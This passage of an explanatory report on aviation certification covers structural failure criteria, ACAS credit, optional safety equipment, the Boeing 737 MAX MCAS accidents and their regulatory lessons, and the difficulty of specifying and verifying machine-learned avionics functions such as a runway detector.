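Quick detection can compensate for poor reliability only up to a limit. If the system fails more than once in 1,000 hours, the factor is 1.5 however short each failure is. Without this limit, a system that failed constantly but recovered within seconds could qualify for a reduced factor.

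The FAA requires checks for failures that reduce the structure's strength below the normal standard, and the crew must learn of them before flight as far as practicable. It also requires that the crew be alerted to any failure that leaves a safety factor below 1.25. The failed wing in the example has a factor of 150/115, or about 1.3, so this second requirement would not apply. EASA allows special periodic inspections for some mechanical and hydraulic parts that automatic monitoring cannot readily check. Older automatic systems usually either worked or stopped, and crews noticed the difference. EASA explains that newer ones need monitoring because they can continue in a degraded mode that the crew may not notice.

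When an airline is allowed to dispatch an aeroplane with a known fault, the structure must meet the same criteria with the fault present and after any further failure. In 2013, the FAA let Airbus take expected operating limitations into account at both stages of the calculation for the A350-900. EASA allowed this only for the rest of the flight, because operating briefly with a fault does not make the remaining equipment less likely to fail in any given hour. The FAA's 2024 rule follows EASA on this point.

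The two authorities still differ on single failures. Airbus, Bombardier and Transport Canada wanted the FAA to exclude any single failure that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing supported including all single failures, and the FAA agreed. Including them all is a sensible precaution because an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for one component is hard to check, and no second component can compensate if the estimate is wrong.

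The curve is also hard to check. In 2022 the FAA proposed simpler and sometimes more conservative criteria, but it returned to the existing formulas after manufacturers objected. It noted that more than twenty years of special conditions had given a satisfactory level of safety. That record supports the approach as a whole but provides little evidence about the lower end of the curve. At a Q of 10⁻⁷, a fleet that flew 100 million hours would spend only ten of them in the failed state and would be unlikely to meet a limit gust in that time.

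Similar arithmetic applies to credit for systems that help after a control jams. The FAA's *Control Systems—General*, a draft circular that accompanied the 2022 proposal, lets manufacturers count automatic reconfiguration when showing that the aircraft can land safely. It puts the rate of jams in service at roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Multiplying this by the 1 in 1,000 limit on further failures gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, in line with the limit for a catastrophe.

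### No credit for the last defence against collision

Large airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they could collide, and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision could be imminent. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires ACAS on large turbine aeroplanes.

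ICAO nevertheless excludes ACAS from the safety calculations that justify separation standards, the minimum distances controllers keep between aircraft. Under its operational concept for air traffic management, separation has to be safe enough by itself, and collision avoidance is a further layer of protection if separation fails. Under ICAO's procedures, controllers also have to provide the same separation whether or not an aircraft has ACAS.

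Suppose, for illustration, that separation must keep the risk of collision to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and that ACAS prevents three out of four collisions. If planners leave ACAS out of the calculation, the actual risk is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. If they were allowed to count it, they could move aircraft closer together until the risk from separation alone was 2 × 10⁻⁸. ACAS would reduce this to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which still meets the target. But passengers would be four times as likely to die in a collision as when ACAS was left out of the calculation, because its entire benefit would have gone into fitting more aircraft into the sky instead of making flights safer.

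The three-in-four figure would also be hard to rely on. ACAS can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. It uses altitudes from the same transponders that supply controllers, so a wrong altitude can defeat both ACAS and the controllers. Its success rate depends on how aircraft approach one another, which would change if planners reduced the separation. It also depends on pilots following its instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the crew of a Tupolev airliner followed the controller's instruction to descend while their ACAS was instructing them to climb. The other aircraft was descending on its own ACAS instruction, and 71 people died in the collision.

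Excluding ACAS overstates the risk of collision, so separation standards may be wider than necessary, which limits traffic and can lengthen routes. A planner could reasonably argue that ACAS should get partial credit, as load alleviation does, with a discount for missing transponders and pilots who don't respond. However, an engineer can measure how often a load-alleviation computer fails and how much load it removes, while the equivalent figures for ACAS are harder to measure because they depend on how two crews and a controller behave in a rare emergency.

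Although ACAS receives no credit, its designers must still provide substantial evidence that it rarely makes things worse, because a wrong instruction could cause a collision between two aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. The evidence an authority needs therefore depends on the harm a function could do as well as on how much credit it receives.

### Safety devices that no requirement depends on

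A private pilot might want to add a terrain warning or a second attitude indicator to an old light aircraft that is already legal without it. If approval costs more than the device, many owners will do without, and the demanding standard will have made them less safe.

In 2016 the FAA issued a policy on non-required safety enhancing equipment (NORSEE) for general aviation aircraft and helicopters. Avionics makers often have to meet a detailed FAA performance standard for each type of equipment, but the policy lets them propose another standard, including their own, for a device that no rule requires. The policy is meant chiefly for devices whose failure would have at most a minor effect, and the owner can't use one to replace a required instrument.

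The argument for lighter evidence is that a device which stops working leaves the aircraft as it was when the authority approved it, so an attitude indicator that goes blank is a nuisance. The argument does not cover false information. An indicator that freezes at wings-level in cloud could mislead the pilot into losing control. The applicant therefore has to consider what the device could cause the pilot to do, as well as whether it could start a fire, drain the electrical supply or disturb other instruments.

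Section 25.1309 divides airliner equipment into two groups, a division that reflects the same concern. The FAA puts a device in the stricter group if its malfunction could have even a minor effect on safety. For a device in the other group, a simple inspection of the installation is usually enough if the device is obviously separate from important systems. If the separation depends on something complex, the FAA may expect a more formal analysis or a design change.

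### When people rely on a function that earned no credit

In all three cases, the authority asks for more evidence the more the safety case relies on the function. The load-alleviation system must be reliable enough to justify each reduction in strength. ACAS isn't needed to justify closer separation, and the optional terrain warning isn't needed to show that the aircraft complies.

But pilots may come to rely on a device whatever its legal status. Suppose that, without a terrain warning, pilots fly dangerously close to the ground on 10 flights in a million, and that a new device prevents 90% of these cases. The rate falls to one in a million. If the pilots then keep a less careful lookout and get into danger five times as often, the rate with the device working is five in a million, half the original. But if the device has failed without their knowledge, the rate is 50 in a million, five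 times the original. The claim that a failed device leaves the aircraft as it was is still true, but it omits the change in the pilots' behaviour.

In 2008, a Spanair MD-82 attempted to take off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, and 154 people died. The crew's checklists were supposed to catch the mistake, with an automatic warning as a backup. The checklists failed, the warning did not sound, and the crew had no indication that it was unavailable. The accident shows how much can depend on a backup, though it doesn't prove that the pilots had become less careful because they expected a warning.

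The objection justifies requiring a failure indication on an optional device and paying some attention to how pilots use the device after approval, but it doesn't justify demanding full evidence for every such device. In the terrain example, pilots would have to become ten times as careless before a working device lost its whole benefit. An engineer can use the strength of the wing to calculate how much an aeroplane relies on load alleviation, and that reliance stays the same until somebody changes the design or the way the aeroplane operates. Pilots' reliance on a device, however, can grow without any change to the equipment. One sign of this would be a rising number of genuine terrain warnings per flight, which an authority would see only if operators recorded and reported the warnings.

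## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about relying on an automatic function?

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had relied on MCAS to show that the aeroplane met the handling requirements.

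On both flights, the flight control computer worked as Boeing's engineers had specified, but it used a false measurement. Reviewers therefore looked mainly at how Boeing had specified MCAS, how serious the company had judged a malfunction to be, and how much the FAA had known.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is a revised version of the 737 Next Generation (NG), with larger engines that Boeing mounted higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the new engines and their housings tend to raise the nose, so a pilot who is already pulling back needs less force to raise it further. Certification requirements don't allow the control column to become too light, because the pilot could then pull the aeroplane into a stall without feeling much resistance.

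MCAS restores the missing force by pivoting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally pivot it to trim the aeroplane, which means removing the steady force they would otherwise have to hold on the column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. MCAS pivots the stabiliser nose-down, so the pilot has to pull the column harder to keep raising the nose.

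The official accounts differ on which requirements made MCAS necessary. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) lists five sections of part 25, which cover manoeuvring, stall demonstrations, stall characteristics, buffeting and flight out of trim, and states that the MAX would not meet the requirements without MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing first added MCAS for high-speed flight, where the aeroplane might have failed the manoeuvring requirements without it. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds because the stall characteristics were unacceptable with only the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabiliser.

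But the FAA also reports that extensive tests after the accidents confirmed the aeroplane's "basic" stall characteristics comply both with and without MCAS. This is hard to reconcile with the team's account, or with the FAA's own list, which includes both sections on stalls. The FAA's statements are compatible only if "basic" stall characteristics exclude the force on the column. In any case, Boeing used MCAS to show compliance, so section 25.672, which covers automatic systems that an aeroplane needs to comply, applied to MCAS.

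### How the original MCAS worked

The original MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. It then worked as follows:

1. A flight control computer compared the angle of attack from one of the aeroplane's two sensors with a threshold that depended on speed.
2. If the angle exceeded the threshold, the computer turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the movement was larger there, up to 2.5 degrees. A movement of that size took about nine seconds.
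3. When the angle fell back below the threshold, the computer returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, the computer gave another nose-down command.

This logic is reasonable if the sensor is correct. A pilot in a tight turn feels the column become heavier and eases off, and the angle of attack falls. But if the sensor is stuck at a high reading, the measured angle stays high whatever the pilot does. The computer then never returns the stabiliser to its earlier position, and each time the pilot uses the trim switches, another nose-down command follows.

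Each command also started from the stabiliser's current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to a single command and there was no limit on the total. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot trims back only 2 degrees, it is 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, and a sixth command takes it to 5 degrees. The FAA found that several commands could put the stabiliser so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevator alone.

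### How its authority grew

Boeing had already used a different version of MCAS on a tanker based on its 767. It first designed the MAX version for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), dates the main change to March 2016, when Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve how the aeroplane behaved in low-speed stalls with the flaps up. The FAA certified the MAX a year later.

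The revised MCAS could act in hard turns and also at low speed and a normal load factor, which are the conditions of an ordinary climb after take-off. A false sensor reading could therefore now trigger MCAS during that climb. The covering letter of the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The FAA has published a final limit of 2.5 degrees for a single MCAS command. Press reports in 2019 put the original limit at 0.6 degrees, which would mean that Boeing roughly quadrupled it, but the earlier figure is less certain. The Joint Authorities Technical Review mentions 0.6 degrees, but as the stabiliser offset in a test of how the aeroplane flies out of trim. Boeing based that offset on how far the pilots' electric trim would move the stabiliser in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. At the MCAS rate, the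 offset would have been about 0.8 degrees.

Boeing reassessed the hazard after the 2016 change. Pilots tried the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard's severity class was unchanged. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the extension to low speeds or the use of MCAS to meet stall requirements, so an FAA engineer who relied on those documents would have been assessing an earlier version of the function.

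The description of MCAS was also fragmented. Boeing had produced many of the MAX documents by revising those for the NG, so the team found details of MCAS's inputs, logic and connections in several places. The FAA did not receive the internal Boeing papers that contained the assumptions behind the hazard assessment, and the summary it did receive came too late to influence the design.

The FAA lets authorised Boeing employees make some approvals on its behalf. The FAA first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated the review to these employees. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design. That is plausible, but the FAA's engineers might have accepted the most important assumption, since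 it was consistent with the FAA's own guidance.

### Did MCAS identify the stall?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned whether Boeing and the FAA had put MCAS in the right category. In recommendation R3.4, it asked the FAA to examine how the airframe stalls without help from any automatic function. If the airframe had unsafe characteristics, the FAA was to review whether the functions that compensated for them were acceptably designed.

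Recommendation R3.5 concerned the stall demonstrations, in which a nose-down pitch that the pilot can't readily stop counts as a sign of the stall. The team thought that MCAS had probably caused the nose-down pitch in Boeing's tests with the flaps and landing gear up by moving the stabiliser. It also questioned the test technique. Boeing's pilots stopped moving the column when another function, the elevator feel shift, made it heavier near the stall, so they may not have pulled hard enough to tell whether they could stop the nose from dropping. The team asked the FAA to decide whether MCAS and the related functions amounted to a stall identification system, the category in which the FAA would put a stick pusher that makes the stall unmistakable.

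The category matters because, under the FAA's flight test guide, a stall identification system is unacceptable if a single failure can trigger it by mistake. The original MCAS could act on one false sensor reading, so if the FAA had put it in this category, existing guidance would have ruled out the single-sensor design, regardless of how severe Boeing considered a malfunction. The team could not settle whether these functions belonged in the category and wrote only that they might. The recommendations came from individual members, because the FAA had not asked the team for a consensus.

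The FAA's finding that the MAX has acceptable basic stall characteristics without MCAS resolves the concern behind R3.4. It also weakens the case for calling MCAS a stall identification system, because an aeroplane that stalls acceptably without one may not need it. But the finding doesn't show that the original demonstrations were sound. If MCAS caused the nose-down pitch in those demonstrations, they were not evidence of how the airframe stalls without MCAS.

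### How serious Boeing judged a malfunction to be

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had classed the loss of MCAS as minor, which meant its probability could be no more than 10⁻³. The team could not tell whether a function that met only this standard was reliable enough to support compliance with the flight requirements. The FAA had not required Boeing to follow separate guidance on this question.

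Boeing classed unintended operation in the normal flight envelope as major, which permits a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Outside the normal envelope, it classed an MCAS failure as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Boeing met the stricter limit partly by counting how rarely the aeroplane flies there:

10⁻³ (the aeroplane is in that part of the envelope) × 10⁻⁴ (MCAS fails) = 10⁻⁷

The second figure is the highest failure probability that would still meet the limit. The calculation resembles the one for a stick pusher. The team objected that Boeing had taken the 10⁻³ from guidance intended for choosing flight tests, not for this purpose. The discount also depends on the malfunction being less serious during normal flight, and both accidents happened soon after take-off.

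The "major" classification in turn depended on the pilots responding correctly. Suppose unintended nose-down commands occurred at the permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each could lead to a crash if the crew responded badly. To keep crashes within the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to cope. If one crew in ten failed, crashes would occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit. Boeing did not do this calculation, and FAA guidance let it assume that the crew would respond correctly.

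### The pilot Boeing assumed

The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its aeroplanes. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal direction. It also assumed that countering the movement would not take exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy column forces, and that trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised. The NTSB considered these assumptions consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance.

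The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the assumed response time to guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The stabiliser moves a little over one degree in four seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome that movement without difficulty. The team found no studies to support these times. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. The three-second figure also dates from an era when crews constantly watched their autopilots. The reaction times of test pilots who know which fault is coming are poor evidence of how quickly an airline crew will recognise it on a routine flight.

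Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the MCAS rate. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor error that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not experience its other effects. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker on the captain's side during take-off and made the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's. The crews were already dealing with these problems when MCAS activated.

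Three crews encountered the fault, including one that had the same aeroplane on the flight just before the Lion Air accident. The table uses the recorded flight data in the NTSB's account.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | Crew's response to MCAS | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20 degrees | Countered several commands, switched off electric trim, switched it on again, then off for the rest of the flight | Landed safely |
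| Lion Air 610 | About 20 degrees | Countered more than 20 commands, but not the last few completely | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59 degrees | Partly countered the first command and fully countered the second, switched off electric trim with the aeroplane still out of trim, then apparently switched it on again | Crashed |

The crew of the flight before the Lion Air accident had dealt with the same problem successfully. After the accident, the FAA drew on that flight to conclude that an average airline crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could diagnose it and deal with it using existing procedures (FAA, 2020, preliminary version of its review). One success was weak evidence for this, especially as the next crew in the same aeroplane had failed. The FAA did order an emergency revision of the runaway stabiliser procedure, which told crews to switch off electric trim and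 leave it off.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them within minutes, but the stabiliser was still out of position. They could then move it only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that turning the wheel takes more force the faster the aeroplane is flying and the further it is out of trim. A crew could therefore choose the right procedure and still have an aeroplane that was very hard to control.

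Pilots also lacked information about MCAS because Boeing removed the description of how it worked from the draft crew operating manual during certification. The removal also left the FAA group that sets training requirements with incomplete information about MCAS.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately allow for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It recommended that the FAA require makers of all US-certified airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a fault whenever they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The NTSB based its report on preliminary accident findings, but later findings about the crews would not change its criticism of the simulator tests, which depends mainly on what Boeing tested.

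### Did the original design break the rules?

*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned and undated document on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, lists the faults that the FAA required Boeing to correct and matches them with rules. It argues that MCAS did not meet section 25.672(c), which requires an aeroplane to remain safely controllable after any single failure of such a system. One false sensor reading had led to unsafe flight, and the flight manual did not describe the problem adequately.

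The document also cites section 25.671, which allows a probable malfunction to have only minor effects, and argues that most people would call the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor probable. It cites section 25.672(a) on warnings. The MAX had an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

The accidents are strong evidence for the argument about section 25.672(c). But the document's claim of a breach is an inference from the FAA's list of corrections, and an authority can order a correction without concluding that the original design broke a particular rule. Section 25.672 also allows pilots to counter a failure by switching the system off, and the MAX had switches for this. Boeing could therefore argue that the aeroplane remained controllable as long as the crew responded as expected. Compliance depends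 largely on whether it was reasonable to expect that response. The simulator tests did not justify expecting it, because they left out the alerts that would accompany a sensor failure.

### What Boeing changed

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software, displays, wiring and procedures. The main changes correspond closely to the faults in the original design.

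| Fault in the original design | Change |
| --- | --- |
| One false sensor reading could trigger MCAS | The computer compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| MCAS could act again each time the pilot released the trim switches | MCAS can act only once until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
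| Repeated commands could add up to more than the elevator could counter | MCAS shuts down if the stabiliser moves too far from its starting position, so the pilot can still hold level flight with the column alone |
| A rare fault in a flight control computer could drive the stabiliser until the crew intervened | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them after a total of one second's disagreement |
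| The sensor disagreement alert depended on an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX |
| Crews struggled to recognise the fault and respond | Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and the FAA required new training |

Comparing the sensors would have been enough to disable MCAS on both accident flights, where the readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. The computer also filters smaller errors by taking the middle value of the two current readings and its previous result. If the sensors show 4 and 9 degrees and the previous result was 5, it uses 5. A sensor that swings back and forth within the permitted difference therefore has little effect.

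Boeing added the cross-check between computers after a wider review found an extremely remote failure that needed prompt action by the crew. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. This was much stricter than the original assessment, which had allowed a design to pass by assuming a four-second response. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), experts who had played no part in the original certification, some from NASA and the US Air Force, also reviewed the changes.

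The redesign makes unwanted action less likely but makes losing MCAS more likely, since one bad sensor can now disable it. This trade-off is sensible if the aeroplane is safe without MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that Boeing's original tests of flight without MCAS were too limited to justify continuing a flight without restricting manoeuvres. With the Speed Trim System (including MCAS) off, test pilots had flown turns only up to 1.6 times normal load and had stopped their stall tests one second after the stick shaker began. During the team's review, Boeing flew turns to about twice normal load and found no unsafe behaviour. The FAA's later stall tests without MCAS added to this evidence.

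The new design can work with one sensor. If a computer detects an electrical fault in one of the two sensors, it ignores that sensor and MCAS uses the other. A false reading from the remaining sensor could still trigger MCAS, but the FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If it did happen, MCAS could give only one command.

### Were the rules misapplied, or did they not foresee MCAS?

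Several existing rules could have exposed the problem. Part 25 already required an aeroplane to survive any single failure in its flight controls, and the NTSB notes that section 25.1309 required the analysis to consider the crew's warning cues. Boeing had chosen to follow the development standard ARP 4754A, under which it should have checked its assumptions and updated its safety assessment as the design changed. On this reading, the FAA needed to enforce its rules more carefully and have more engineers to do so.

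There is also good evidence that the rules were not written with such a function in mind. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that MCAS used the stabiliser to change the feel of the column rather than to trim the aeroplane, a use "that the regulations never accounted for". The team thought a formal FAA paper on this new use would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

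The rule for modified aircraft left another gap because it required Boeing to assess only each change and the areas it affected. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the NG, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside this assessment even though they affected MCAS. The team recommended that manufacturers also examine the areas that affect a change. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing process for modified aircraft, which suggests that stricter enforcement would not have closed the gap.

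Misapplied rules explain the single-sensor design better than missing rules do. The FAA could have seen, using existing concepts, that one false reading could move the stabiliser repeatedly, and a realistic simulator test could have shown that crews might not cope. Boeing would then have had to class the malfunction as more severe. If it had been classed as catastrophic, the existing ban on single failures would have ruled out the design.

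Gaps in the rules better explain why so few people asked the right questions. The guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and the process for certifying modified aircraft drew attention away from the sensors, which had not changed. The FAA therefore had reason to enforce its existing rules more carefully and to rewrite its guidance on pilot response.

### What carries over to machine learning

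MCAS was conventional software with logic written by engineers, so the accidents provide no evidence about how a trained model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, how much training data is enough, or whether learned functions are more dangerous than ones written by engineers.

The 737 MAX accidents show that written logic is not sufficient for safety. MCAS had a defined response to a high angle-of-attack reading, and the computer carried it out. But the requirements did not provide a safe response to a false reading that persisted while the pilot kept trimming. A machine-learned function in the same position could have the same problems with a faulty sensor, an outdated safety assessment or an unrealistic assumption about the crew, however well its developers had trained it.

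MCAS was much easier to correct than a learned function might be. Engineers could trace the repeated commands to the reset logic and replace it with a rule allowing one activation per event. Developers of a learned function may find no single rule to replace, and retraining the function to correct one response can change others.

Boeing's other protections do not depend on how the computer calculates its command, so a limit on stabiliser movement would work equally well with a learned function. The sensor comparison is harder to apply to a learned function because it relies on two sensors measuring the same angle, and on engineers knowing that a difference of more than 5.5 degrees is abnormal. A camera system that detects runways may have no second measurement of the same kind, and two cameras connected to the same trained model could produce matching errors that a comparison would not detect.

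## Why is a machine-learned function only partly specified?

Conventional software such as MCAS is relatively easy to correct because the standards for airborne software require every piece of code to have a written requirement. A machine-learned function can have written requirements for the system as a whole and for the code that does its arithmetic. Between those two levels, it has training examples and a large set of numbers fitted to them, instead of the detailed requirements that conventional software has.

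### From a safety goal to a line of code

Under ARP4754 and DO-178C, the usual standards for aircraft systems and software, engineers refine requirements in layers. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, draws these layers as a chain from a safety goal, through requirements for the aircraft, its functions and its systems, to high-level software requirements and finally code. Engineers mainly validate requirements in the upper layers and verify each lower layer against the one above it.

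For example, the safety goal of a landing gear warning is that no crew lands with the wheels up by mistake. From this, engineers derive a system requirement to warn the crew in time, and then a software requirement to sound the horn when the aeroplane is below 800 feet (an invented figure), the flaps are in the landing position and at least one wheel is not locked down. A programmer implements this as a single decision with three conditions.

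Engineers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this is meant to ensure that every requirement is implemented and every line of code has a purpose.

Testers derive their tests from the requirement, not the code. Four tests are enough to show that each condition matters, because changing any one condition in test 1 silences the horn.

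| Test | Below 800 feet | Landing flap | A wheel not locked | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Horn sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Silence |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Silence |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Silence |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code these tests have run. The simplest measure is statement coverage, which reaches 100% when the tests run every statement at least once (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). DO-178C requires this for level C software. For level B, the tests must also take every decision both ways. Level A needs modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. The four tests in the table meet the level A requirement.

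Coverage is useful because it exposes code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. Suppose a programmer has left in a line that mutes the horn whenever a maintenance flag is on. The flag isn't in any requirement, so no requirements-based test turns it on, and the coverage report lists the muting line as never run. The developers then have to remove the line or write and test a requirement for it.

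Full test coverage can't reveal a missing requirement. If the flaps jam in the up position and the crew forgets to lower the wheels, the horn stays silent, even though the software passes all four tests with full coverage. Engineers have to catch such omissions during validation. It is also unclear how much safety the whole process provides. Graydon and Holloway point out in the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards "work".

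### Where the chain breaks for a runway detector

An engineer can write a system requirement for a detector that finds the runway in images from a camera on the aeroplane's nose. With invented figures again, the requirement could be that in daylight, between one and three kilometres from the runway, the detector must find the runway in 99% of images and locate its centreline to within five metres.

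A neural network could do this job. Its first layer receives the brightness of each pixel as a number, multiplies these numbers by fitted values called weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. The next layer does the same with those totals, and the last layer gives the position of the runway. The weights start out random, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error between the network's outputs and the marked positions.

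No requirement defines which patterns of pixels make a runway. People recognise runways easily, but nobody has written a rule that works despite worn paint, wet asphalt, low sun and a straight road running alongside. The developers chose machine learning because no such rule exists. Without one, engineers also cannot refine the system requirement into detailed software requirements, as they normally would.

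The system requirement can't complete the specification, because a percentage doesn't determine the right output for any particular image. A 99% requirement allows the detector to miss 1,000 images in a test of 100,000. If 1,000 of the images show snow-covered runways, the detector can miss every one of them and still pass. The engineer could add a 99% requirement for snow, but a detector could meet it while missing every snow-covered runway at dusk.

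In practice, the data take the place of the missing requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe how they built a system that recognises airport signs and checked it against the existing standards. They treat the data sets as high-level software requirements, because the data directly define how the network behaves. They also required the data sets to include images from three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, with three ranges each for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. Tags link the images to these requirements, so a reviewer can see at once if there are no images of fog.

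This restores a useful part of the tracing, but not all of it. The listed values allow 1,296 combinations (3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), but the requirements list the values separately, so a data set could satisfy them without a single image of snow at dusk. Covering every combination would still leave gaps, because a data set "at best provides an incomplete description of the problem", according to *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

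Tracing from the implementation back to the requirements is harder. The gear warning's behaviour is determined by its code, but the detector's behaviour is determined mostly by its weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights individually. Each weight can affect the output for many images. If a reviewer asks why a weight is 0.37 and not 0.36, the only answer is that training produced that value.

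Structural coverage can still be measured for a machine-learned function, but the result means very little. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The code consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and one image runs all of them. Even the step that replaces negative totals with zero will normally take both branches many times during one image. In the gear warning, coverage exposed an unwanted line of code that muted the warning, because no test ran that line. Coverage would not expose a learned tendency to ignore snow-covered runways, because the tendency would be spread across weights that every image uses.

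Several parts of the conventional certification process still work. Engineers can write a complete requirement for the code that runs the network, specifying which numbers to multiply by which weights and the order in which to add the results. They can trace that code to the requirement, test it against independently calculated results, and use coverage analysis to find code that no requirement calls for. Dmitriev and colleagues left the camera and the software that prepares its images out of their study because conventional methods can handle both. The safety assessment of the whole system also stays largely the same.

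Developers can also check that the network on the aircraft matches the one they trained by running the same images on both and comparing the outputs. This is an ordinary test with a known right answer. It is useful because training usually takes place on powerful computers with different software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the move to aircraft hardware can introduce subtle discrepancies. But all of this evidence concerns whether the aircraft computer does the calculation correctly, and even when it does, the trained network can still locate the runway on a nearby road.

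### A fixed network can be fully deterministic

Many accounts wrongly attribute this problem to non-determinism. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) lists the "non-deterministic nature" of neural networks among the reasons they are hard to verify. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a working group at the European standards body for aviation equipment, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) claims that a trained network does not satisfy DO-178C's assumption that the same input gives the same output.

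A detector with fixed weights carries out one long calculation and gives the same answer each time for the same image. Randomness can come from elsewhere. Training normally starts from random weights. Many language models choose each word partly by a random draw, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* correctly gives as a reason why identical inputs can produce different outputs. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the rounding. A detector needs no random draw, and its developers can freeze the weights and fix the order of addition.

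The same paper quotes a much better description from a report by EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops automatic pilots: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The calculation is exact, but the detector has no requirement that determines the right answer for each image.

If a detector behaved randomly, engineers could learn about it by showing it the same image a thousand times. A fixed network gives the same output each time, so repeating the test adds nothing. Determinism lets investigators reproduce an error after an incident by replaying the recorded image, but it gives no assurance about images the developers have not tried. Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly say that a model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". They add that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, but developers would have to demonstrate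 that for each network.

Some learned functions do have a complete requirement. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, mention a neural network for collision avoidance that imitates an already validated table of instructions, so the right output for any input is the one in the table. Collins Aerospace has used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. In both cases, the developers can generate the right answer for any input they choose, although they still can't trace individual weights to requirements. The only reference for the runway detector's output is a person's judgement of each image.

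### What the standards bodies found

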